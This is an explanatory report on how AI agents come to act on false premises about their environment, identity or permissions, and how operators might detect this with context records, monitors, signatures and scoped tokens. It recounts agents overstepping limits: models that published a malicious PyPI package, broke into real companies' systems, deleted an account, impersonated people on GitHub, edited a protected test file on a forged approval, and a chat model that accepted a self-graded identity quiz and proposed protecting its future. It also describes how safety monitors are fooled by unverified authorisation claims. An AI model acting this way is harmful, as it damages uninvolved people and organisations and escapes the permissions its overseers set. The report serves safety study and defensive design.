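# Detecting when an AI agent has accepted false premises about its operating context

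## What it means for an agent to accept a false premise

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again. Before the user's first message, the operator (the company or person who deploys the agent) usually supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the agent's role, tools and limits. Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

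Whether an action does harm often depends more on the situation than on the action. A command that safely deletes ten thousand rows from a practice database can cause an outage if it is run on a live one. An agent's operating context is the set of facts about its situation that bear on what it may do: its environment, its principals (the people and systems it answers to), its permissions, the rules that apply to it and the history of the task. The agent can observe very little of this directly, so it relies on text, which may be wrong because somebody lied, a note was out of date, or the operator made a mistake.

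### An invented example

In an invented example, a retailer asks an agent to tidy a customer database full of duplicate and abandoned accounts. The system prompt allows the agent to read, merge and flag records, but requires the database owner's approval for any deletion. Partway through, the agent reads in a maintenance ticket that the host is a staging copy, which engineers use to test changes, and that deletions there are pre-approved. Both claims are false. The host is the live production system, and the owner has approved nothing. The agent's login would still let it delete the rows. The false claims may be an honest mistake, since an engineer may have copied the wording from last month's ticket about a different machine.

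A premise is a claim about the operating context on which an agent's reasoning or action depends. In this case, "The host is a staging copy" is a premise, but "The accounts table has a postcode column" is not, because it doesn't affect what the agent may do. An agent has accepted a premise if it relies on that premise when it acts.

The term "acceptance" comes from philosophy. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes it as taking a proposition as a premise in practical reasoning and action. Her example is a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while she argues the case, although the evidence has persuaded her that he is guilty. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that acceptance varies with the context in which a person reasons, and distinguished it from mere supposition and pretence. These philosophers also treat acceptance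 as something a person chooses. For software agents, it makes sense to drop that requirement, since a transcript can't show whether the agent made such a choice, and to require only that the premise helps produce the action. Whether the model also believes the premise in any richer sense can stay open.

An agent relies on a premise only if it would have acted differently without accepting it. If the retailer's agent would have deleted the rows even if it had seen the word "production", it has a serious fault, but that fault is not accepting the staging claim.

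### Five kinds of premise

Premises about the environment concern where the agent is working, especially whether the systems it touches are live, simulated or set up for practice. The staging claim is one example.

Premises about identity and authority concern who is giving instructions and what that person is entitled to ask for. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested five chat models with a user who claimed to have helped develop them.

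A premise about permission and scope concerns what the agent may do and to which systems. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, attached the sentence "this action is authorized" to requests such as giving a contractor temporary read access to an analytics dashboard. Whether such a request is acceptable depends entirely on whether it was actually approved.

An agent can also accept a false premise about whether a rule still binds it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents a repair task and a rule against changing a certain test file. In some runs, Zhang added a forged message that a principal had authorised the change. The rule still applied, so an agent that edited the file because of the message was acting on a false premise.

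Some premises are about past events, such as that a backup ran, a customer consented, or a colleague checked the list. If a handover note wrongly records last night's backup as successful, a deletion looks reversible to an agent that believes the note, when it isn't.

These kinds of premise overlap (Zhang's forged message is as much about permission as about rules), but separating them helps a checker choose which records to consult. An inventory of machines shows what a host is, a login system shows who is asking, and a backup log shows whether the backup ran.

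### How a false premise gets in

The operator's own instructions are the most awkward route for a false premise, because designers generally intend the system prompt to take priority over other text. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its prompts for certain hacking exercises had described the environment as a simulation without internet access when access was open, an error that involved no attacker.

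An agent can accept a false premise from a user who is lying or from one who is honestly mistaken. Security researchers use the word jailbreak for a user's attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, often through role-play or gradual escalation. A false claim of identity can serve as a jailbreak. A user who sincerely misremembers an approval is not attempting one, but the agent may still end up accepting a false premise. A model that rejects a false claim at first may also accept it if the user persists. All five models in Abbas and Xu's study rejected the bare claim to be a developer. The user, who never presented a credential, then suggested that the model write its own test of developer knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 set the questions, graded the answers and returned the verdict "Verified", and Llama 3.2 accepted the identity in much the same way.

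Documents and tool results are a third route. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists retrieved documents, web pages, tool output and messages from other agents among the outside material an agent draws on. Prompt injection plants instructions in such material, whereas premise injection needs only a false statement about the rules or the situation. The ticket in the database case, for example, makes deletion look harmless without ordering it.

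The damage a false statement does depends on how much the agent trusts its source. In an experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), agents received one scripted falsehood through a channel they ordinarily consulted. Agents with a trusting relation to that channel then performed roughly 900 futile acts per run, while agents with a distrusting relation performed none. The two groups differed only in their declared trust relation.

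Stored memory can turn a passing error into a lasting one. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents kept text files of what they had learned, and one file contained the false lesson that towers must be built by throwing blocks because placing them does not stack them reliably. When the experimenters deleted every mention of this lesson, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose. A claim can also stay in memory after the warning attached to it is lost. Hu had five language models shorten notes in which an authorisation was labelled "unverified". Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the shortened notes no longer conveyed that the authorisation was unverified. This loss came from ordinary compression, without any planted text.

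Finally, an agent can supply the false premise itself. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that invent a missing email address or assume that a policy allows something, and operating-system agents that assume properties of a machine without checking. Screening the incoming text cannot catch such a premise because the text never contained it. In *Where Reliability Lives*, a self-generated false belief led to an average of 828 futile acts, close to the number caused by the planted one.

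### Four states that look alike in a transcript

Suppose someone searches the record of the database run and finds the agent writing that the host is a staging copy. The agent could have been in any of four states when it wrote this.

| State | What the transcript contains | Has the agent accepted the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The agent notes that the ticket describes the host as staging, and looks up the host list | No |
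| Supposition within a frame | A user asks for a clean-up plan on the supposition that the host is staging; the agent writes the plan and runs nothing | No |
| Stated belief | The agent writes that it is confident the host is staging; no action depends on this yet | Not established |
| Action | The agent deletes rows without approval, and without the ticket's claims it would have asked first | Yes |

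A frame is a declared setting, such as a story, a hypothetical or an exercise, within which statements are not claims about the world. It has long been hard to tell from a person's words alone whether they believe a statement or are speaking within a frame. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that a person might have when saying that a chatbot is conscious, from strategic pretence through imagination and acceptance to delusion, and the person can use the same sentence in every case.

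In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. The model reliably took on the characters and asserted their outdated views, but a classifier that detects truth and falsehood from the model's internal activity registered little change. They add that the classifier may be measuring something close to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even so, a check that treated every false sentence in a role-play as acceptance of a false premise would be wrong most of the time.

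We reserve the word "acceptance" for action partly because the harm comes from action, and partly because action leaves evidence independent of the agent's account of itself. Zhang counted a run as a violation only if tool records or file fingerprints showed a change to the protected file. In one set of seven runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the forged permission led the agent to treat the edit as a real option in five, and it made the edit in two. The numbers are small, but they show that counting the runs in which the agent took the permission seriously is different from counting the runs in which it acted.

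Defining acceptance by an agent's actions still usually allows detection before serious harm, because an agent tends to act on a premise several times before the irreversible step. If the database agent skips a backup because "this is only staging", it has already relied on the claim, but it has not yet deleted the customers' records.

### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen asks whether we should presume that people's assertions express what they believe or what they accept. For agents, it is safest to presume neither, because an agent can state a premise without acting on it, or act on a premise without stating it.

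An agent can state a premise without acting on it. After Qwen and Mistral had returned "Verified", Abbas and Xu asked whether the new status unlocked anything, and both models answered that it did not. Those answers are only statements. Llama 3.2 gives firmer evidence because it kept refusing actual requests for API keys and internal addresses from the person it had just accepted as its developer. Abbas and Xu count an explicit confirmation as false authentication whether or not anything follows from it. Their definition is sensible for their purpose, but it is broader than acceptance.

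An agent can also report the truth and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the model gpt-oss-20b through a small text maze. They describe three cases in which the model chose a direction even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Three cases in a toy maze don't show how common this is. The researchers also cut the model's reasoning short at many points and forced a choice, to find when its preferred move stopped changing. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the written reasoning also announced a choice, the preference had settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). So the model may still be weighing a question in its chain of thought when the answer no longer affects its action.

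Investigators have drawn the wrong conclusion from an agent's stated beliefs. In a later assessment of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude had believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. Investigators can use a stated belief to identify which premise to test, but it does not establish whether the agent relied on that premise.

### What someone building a check would have to do

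A monitor is a separate program or model that reads an agent's run and flags or blocks parts of it. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. A monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. One of Hu's monitors, Qwen2.5-14B, refused essentially all of 40 risky requests when the "unverified" label was visible, but it also refused all 16 safe ones. After the notes had passed through a summariser and a memory compressor, it refused none of the safe requests but approved the risky ones 57% of the time. When the label was visible, the monitor was reacting to it rather than distinguishing risky requests from safe ones.

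For the retailer, the work would come in roughly this order:

1. Write down what is true of the agent's situation, and how somebody verified each item, in a context record kept outside the agent's conversation. Until the record lists the host as production, nobody can show that the ticket is false.
2. Check claims of identity and permission against the systems that hold the answer. Here that means asking the database owner, or the approval log.
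3. Screen tickets, messages and stored memory for statements that conflict with the record, preferably before the agent reads them.
4. Compare the agent's reasoning with the evidence it has seen. Live customer orders arriving on a supposed practice copy ought to have given it pause.
5. Question the agent, then replay the run with the ticket altered, to find out whether the deletion really depended on the staging claim.
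6. Look for the premise in the model's internal activity, if the retailer has that kind of access.
7. Separate acceptance from fiction, hypotheticals and authorised tests, including the days when the host really is a staging copy.
8. Measure both error rates and set the alert threshold, which also depends on how rare real cases are.
9. Decide what an alert does. It might hold the delete command until the owner replies, while the agent carries on merging duplicates that it has permission to merge.

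## Real cases of agents acting on false premises

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' computer systems during a security exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, first described three of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added the fourth and judged the first three much more harshly.

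### The exercises and the error in their prompts

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the participant must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so it runs them without the safeguards that would normally block such work. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises in all four cases, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

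The prompts described a simulation without internet access. The practice networks were simulated and the companies in them were fictional, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines had a live internet connection. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag, so a model that strayed out of the practice network had no list of permitted targets to check the false description against.

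### Two models that called the internet a simulation

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It had read in a document that someone at its fictional target would install a certain package from PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package there and wait for the target to install it.

Mythos 5 nearly recognised that it was on the real internet long before it published anything. When it met PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that they smelled like the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that a malicious upload to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic gave two of the model's reasons. The model did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the sites' security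 certificates, and it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged.

More contrary evidence followed. The model needed an email account to register with PyPI and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. A CTF is unlikely to require any of this. It eventually found a free email provider, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages on isolated machines to inspect them, but Mythos 5 thought the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session timed out.

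An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, investigated much more thoroughly whether its environment was real and still got it wrong. Partway through its run, the exercise's target machine reached its 24-hour limit and shut down automatically. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether that internet was real. A well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which suggested a fake. But other results suggested it was real, including a certificate that exactly matched the publicly known one. The model concluded that it had reached a sealed replica of the entire internet, set in the future.

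The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It mistook the machines near its old target for other competitors' machines and attacked several of them. It gained access to one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. (Anthropic first wrote that it had gained access to several, and corrected this a day later.) Eventually the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Of the four models, only this one ended its attack because it had recognised the truth. It may have stopped by chance, since it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

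### Two models that thought the target belonged to the exercise

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched for anything else the company owned and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model saw that the company was real, and its reasoning refers to a real website and counts 433 real users. It still assumed that the company was a legitimate target because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

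Opus 4.7 downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and collected chat histories. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. Four runs attacked the same company, and in all four the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

The false premise here was about permission. Opus 4.7 already knew the site was live, and when Anthropic added a clue saying so to a replay, the model attacked about as often as before. A notice that access was not permitted usually stopped it from attacking.

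OpenAI's models made a very similar mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which the models accidentally had internet access and broke into a real website that shared its name with the test's fictional company. The confusion is therefore not unique to Claude, but Irregular built both tests, so the two cases are weak evidence of how easily agents elsewhere would make the same mistake.

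The oldest incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6. The model broke its own exercise by giving the target a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer reach the target and issued a command to abort the task, but a second configuration fault made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the rest of the run.

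The model was unable to leave, so it looked for other ways to reach the target and found a route to the internet. There it found a third party's machine and took it to be part of the CTF. It used a password from a file to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

This model assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. It cited clues such as several machines having started at the same time, as they would in a freshly built CTF. It once wrote that the hosts were probably not part of its challenge and might be random cloud machines, but such doubts appear in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. It never asked whether anyone had authorised the attack. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely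 than the others and is less worried by it, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the testing set-up than to a failure of the models' alignment. It wrote that the prompt and the open connection had led Claude to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It added that designers of security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself reveal the error. Anthropic still said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

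By September Anthropic had concluded that the models showed two faults. One was "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The other was "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what Claude had believed.

New tests, mostly on Mythos 5, led to the change. When fresh copies of that model were shown each tool result on its own, they judged that most came from real systems. When Anthropic edited the run to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. Only an unmistakable statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

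This last result suggests that Mythos 5 had accepted the premise, because it dropped its original plan when the premise was flatly contradicted. But the September findings undermine the idea that it had reached this view by weighing the evidence fairly. An agent can rely on a premise it holds mainly because the premise lets it carry on, and in that case a few more hints that the premise is false may not help.

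Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes none of this would have happened in properly isolated environments. It also reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

It found no single cause in training, but two of its findings help explain why a model might so readily conclude that it is in a simulation. First, many training environments really are simulations, so a model in doubt may lean towards that answer. Second, in about 0.025% of the episodes in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the ground that the website or application was fake. The model was right about that, but it was practising reasoning that leads to serious mistakes when the website is real.

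Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task cannot be done and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving these environments out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a broader set of them showed less biased reasoning than the released model.

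### What outsiders have said, and what METR has yet to say

Some early commentary was about who was to blame. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) accepted that stumbling through an open connection is different from breaking out of a sealed environment, but said the difference was not especially comforting because people will keep configuring systems badly. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would require prosecutors to investigate. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power.

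We can't tell from these comments whether the models' premises were reasonable. Somebody outside Anthropic has to study the runs to determine that. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

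No findings from that investigation were public by early November 2026. In the meantime, METR has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from an internal company report and did not have the access that the incident agreement provides. A longer METR report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation. For now, most of what is known about why the four models acted as they did comes from the company that built them.

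### A test in which the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also had an incident with Mythos 5 in late July 2026. It had set the model a CTF on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to see what they can do. Even so, the agent acted on a false premise, which it supplied itself.

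Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the run that AISI documented most fully. After the exercise's intended methods failed, the agent noticed that one of the practice machines regularly contacted GitHub, and it wrongly assumed that an unrelated project there belonged to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent created fake accounts, posed as real people and vouched for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

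iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". Even so, it seems to have accepted the false premise that the developers were part of the test. In the PyPI run, by contrast, the same model had treated the date 2026 as evidence that the scenario was staged.

Replays by Anthropic suggest that the premise mattered a good deal to starting the attack but very little to continuing it. According to Infobae, when Anthropic edited the agent's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that it might harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the agent stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it received explicit evidence that the developers were real. False belief is therefore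 a poor explanation for why the agent continued.

AISI's interpretation is close to the one Anthropic gave in September. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 often acknowledged the risk of harm and proceeded, and that its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. This is useful corroboration because AISI did not build the model, but it concerns a different incident and cannot replace METR's investigation of the four incidents.

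### When the user supplies the falsehood

In the cases described above, the people running the exercise were honest. In GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the users reportedly deceived Claude by presenting their hacking as legitimate security testing.

If that is what happened, the false premise was about identity and permission, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, but this time somebody had designed it to be believed. A model could recognise every target as real and still be deceived, because legitimate security testers also work on real systems. The question would be whether each system's owner had agreed to the test, which the user's description of the job cannot establish. The cover story alone would also not show that Claude had accepted it.

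### What the cases share, and how little they can show

In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 at least had a plan that might have worked inside the exercise. The other three Claude models, and the agent in AISI's GitHub run, turned to outside systems after their assigned target had disappeared, broken or resisted them. They then expanded their idea of the exercise to include whatever they could reach. Between them, they assumed that neighbouring machines belonged to other competitors, that a company with the right name was a partner of the organisers, and that a volunteer maintaining free software was a character in the scenario.

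Anthropic's false statement about internet access partly explains how its four incidents began, but the models also made substantial false assumptions of their own. Nothing in Opus 4.7's prompt indicated that a real company had agreed to an attack. AISI's run involved no mistaken internet connection, yet the agent still invented a link between its target and a stranger's project. Correcting the operator's error would therefore have removed only some of the false premises.

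A plain statement of scope might have helped more. None of Anthropic's four prompts contained one, and Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. This is plausible because an agent with a list of permitted machines does not need to work out whether the others are real. However, the original exercises did not test this, and the replays suggest that a reminder works much less well after an agent has spent a few steps on something else.

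The evidence for broader conclusions is thin. The four Claude incidents include seven runs, four of which attacked the same company. All seven involved one developer's models in one firm's exercises, with safeguards off and instructions to break into something. Each model faced a different exercise, so we can't use the outcomes to rank the models. We also can't use the incidents to estimate how common false premises are, because Anthropic found them by searching its records for signs of internet access. That search could easily miss an agent that accepted a false approval and changed the wrong file on an internal system.

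Anthropic has tried to collect more cases by recreating the situation artificially. In its simulated CTF, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those runs, which probably raised the rates. A more serious problem is that whenever a model justified its actions by saying the environment was simulated, it was correct. The rates show how these models act in a simulation they have recognised, and it is uncertain how far they apply to an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation.

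## Recording the true context and checking claims of identity and permission

The retailer's agent read a ticket that described the live database as a staging copy. To notice the error, a checker needs a correct description of the database from a source that the ticket's writer could not edit. The context record is meant to be that source.

### Building the record

The operator can most easily decide what belongs in the record by listing the actions that could do harm and asking what would have to be true for each to be acceptable. Deleting customer accounts requires the database owner's approval, and approval for the staging host does not cover the production host, so the record needs both the approval and the identity of the host. It also needs the date of the last good backup, but it can leave out the postcode column. A short record is easier to keep current than a full description of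 the system, which matters because a stale record can mislead a checker as badly as the ticket misled the agent.

Each item needs a source that nobody can change by writing to the agent. That rules out the system prompt and the agent's own notes. Each item also needs the date of the last check and some idea of how long that check stays good. The name of the database owner may hold for months, but an engineer can repurpose a host in an afternoon. For the database job, the record might look like this:

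| Premise | Recorded value | Source | Last verified | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host is | Production | Hosting platform's machine identifier; live orders arriving | Today, 08:55 | Before any deletion |
| Approval to delete | None | Approval log, confirmed with the owner | Today, 08:56 | Before any deletion |
| Who can approve | The database owner | Staff directory | Monday | Monthly |
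| What the agent may do | Read, merge and flag records | Job form approved by the owner | Monday | When the job changes |
| Last good backup | Last night | Backup log and a trial restore | Today, 07:30 | Daily |

The agent can read this table, but only the operator's software and staff should be able to change it. Abbas and Xu propose a similar rule for a user's role. Their entry records the role, who issued it, how strong the evidence is and when it expires. Text written by a model cannot create or upgrade the issuer or the strength of evidence. They worry that a model might write a summary containing "role=developer, status=verified", and that a later component would treat it as fact, though they did not observe this.

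Ordinary prose is an unreliable way to record a verification status, even when a summary keeps the wording. When Hu replaced a weak summariser with a better one, the share of notes that kept some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. Two monitors reading the better notes still approved 48% and 43% of the risky requests, compared with at most 4% when they could see the original "unverified" label. The better summariser tended to put the authorisation in the main clause and the caveat at the end, where a reader could no longer tell what it applied to. Hu therefore recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, as a row of the table does.

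### Checking an incoming claim

Suppose the ticket reads "staging host, deletions pre-approved". The checker first splits this into two claims, since one could be true and the other false, and rewrites them more specifically as "this host is a staging copy" and "the database owner has approved deletions on this host". A language model can do both steps. Ordinary software then finds the matching item in the record for each claim and gives the claim one of three statuses.

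A claim is supported if it agrees with the recorded value and the last check is still current. It is contradicted if it conflicts with a current value. It is unverifiable if the record has no matching item, or if the item has expired and nobody can reach its source.

The staging claim is contradicted. If the retailer requires every approval to go through the log, an empty log contradicts the approval claim too. If the owner sometimes approves things by telephone, an empty log on its own leaves the approval claim unverifiable, and someone has to ask her. The agent is not permitted to delete anything in either case.

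A ticket that contradicts the record may still be right, because an engineer may have turned the host into a staging copy ten minutes ago. The contradiction should prompt a new query to the hosting platform. If the answer has changed, the record should be updated from that answer, never from the ticket.

An unverifiable claim should leave the agent's permissions unchanged, though the agent can still ask about it. I would make an exception for claims that only narrow what the agent may do, such as a note that lawyers have told the company to preserve a certain table. Obeying such a note does little harm while somebody checks it. The exception shouldn't last indefinitely, because an attacker could use false restrictions to stop the agent from working.

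Hu compared how often monitors approved risky actions when there was no claim of authorisation and when there was a claim explicitly marked as unverified. An unverified claim should not raise approval, but with Qwen2.5-3B approval rose from 4% to 99%. With Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 75% to 9%, so the label made that model more cautious. But when Hu removed the label and left the bare claim, the larger model's approval reached 98%, the same as when a note described the action as verified. On a separate set of 250 unsafe agent actions, an unsupported claim of authorisation raised average approval across nine models from 53% to 74%.

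Hu also tried telling the monitors to reject authorisation that nobody had verified. Some followed the instruction, some still approved risky actions, and others began to refuse legitimate ones. Most of these models are small, and larger ones may do better. But a few lines of code can look up the status and withhold the permission, so there is little reason to leave this rule to a model's judgement.

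### A quiz that the model wrote and graded

When a chat user claims a role, the conversation usually contains nothing that could confirm it. Kulkarni and Tawade (2026), in *Unverifiable Identity Claims as a Structural Vulnerability in LLMs*, call the general problem an authorisation verification gap. As Abbas and Xu summarise it, models can change their behaviour in response to claims of identity or permission that they cannot check against anything outside the conversation. Abbas and Xu's own experiment starts after a model has correctly rejected such a claim.

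They used ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through the ordinary chat interfaces, and ran Llama 3.2 on a Windows computer. With the four hosted models, the user began by claiming to have been on the team that originally developed the model, and asked whether the model could verify this from the conversation alone. All four answered that they could not. Llama also rejected the claim when the user offered no evidence, in a longer conversation that began with questions about its internal design.

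The user then asked each hosted model to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, and to give a verdict of Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify. The answers combined published information about the model's family with detailed engineering explanations.

Claude declined to set the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one, treated it as a test of knowledge and returned Cannot Verify. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, returned Verified, welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and proprietary metrics. It could not have checked the answers, but it decided they were consistent with what a developer would know. Llama concluded that the user was its original developer and proposed that they work together to protect its future.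 It also began to describe internal settings it claimed to see directly, and some of what it wrote about its surroundings did not fit the Windows computer it was running on.

Harder questions would not have fixed this. The same model chose the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and graded the result, so nothing outside the conversation confirmed who was answering. Someone could get convincing answers from public documentation, a leak, a colleague or another model. At best, the quiz shows that the user knows a lot about language models.

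Abbas and Xu afterwards probed two models, Qwen and Mistral. Both answered that the new status did not change their permissions, though neither had tools to misuse.

The study is small, with one outcome for each of five models and no rates, so we can't tell how often Qwen would return Verified if somebody repeated the conversation. We also can't tell whether an agent that can run a delete command would keep identity and permission apart as well as these chat models did. Even so, the failures justify a rule that no verdict reached in conversation should ever change the identity field in the context record.

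### Credentials that a conversation cannot create

An authenticated channel lets software establish who sent a message without relying on the message's wording. Abbas and Xu point out that computer security already has well-developed methods for this.

One way to check that an approval is genuine is a digital signature. The database owner holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the retailer's software holds the matching public key. When the owner sends an approval, her software computes a signature from the message and the private key. The retailer's software then uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. The message should also carry an expiry time and a unique number, or someone could copy last month's genuine approval and send it again.

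Another is the access token, a credential that a login service issues for a limited time and a limited set of actions. The database checks the token on every request. OAuth, a widely used standard, defines how services issue these tokens, and a related standard, token exchange, lets a service swap one token for another when it acts on somebody's behalf. In the retailer's case, the agent would normally hold a token for reading, merging and flagging. If the owner approved a deletion, the approval system would issue a second token covering the approved rows for an hour. Without that second token, the database would reject the delete command even if the agent believed everything in the ticket. At present the agent's login allows deletion at any time, so the model's judgement is the only safeguard.

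Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested this kind of external check on payments. He describes the danger of a confused deputy, a program that uses its real authority for somebody who lacks it. His checker, ScopeGate, sits between the agent and its tools and examines whether a call is within scope, is authorised, exceeds a money limit or repeats an earlier call. It refuses any call that no rule allows. LangChain, a framework for building agents, let an unauthorised payout through under its default settings, and ScopeGate blocked the identical call. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten is too few to say much about false alarms. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that blocking a call contains the problem but does not cure it, and the agent may well still hold the false premise afterwards.

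A valid signature establishes who sent a message, but not whether its factual claims are true. If the owner signs "I approve deleting these rows", her statement creates the permission, so the signed message can go into the record as a source. If an engineer signs "this host is staging", the host may still be production even if the signature is genuine. So factual claims need the lookup described above, whoever signs them.

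Someone must also vouch for the keys. Within one company, the staff directory can do this, but agents from other organisations are harder to verify. *Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a 2026 position paper, objects that signed "agent cards" and similar identity schemes depend on a cooperative issuer. An openly released model may have no provider to issue anything, and a hostile provider has reasons to make its agents hard to trace. If an agent has no trustworthy issuer, a checker cannot verify its claim.

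Authentication at the start of a job can also become a poor guide later. An agent that logged in properly at nine may have read a false ticket by ten, but its login is still valid. *SoK* (Shi, 2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorisation in agent systems, calls for research on dynamic authorisation, in which permissions can change as the situation does. The record's "check again" column is a crude version of dynamic authorisation.

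### Ranking text by its source

Keys and tokens work on the systems around the model. Developers have also tried to make the model itself treat text differently depending on its source. This approach, called the instruction hierarchy, goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, which gives a stranger's web page as much control over the machine as the machine's owner has. It proposes ranking messages, with the application developer's system message first, then the user's message, then material returned by tools such as a web search.

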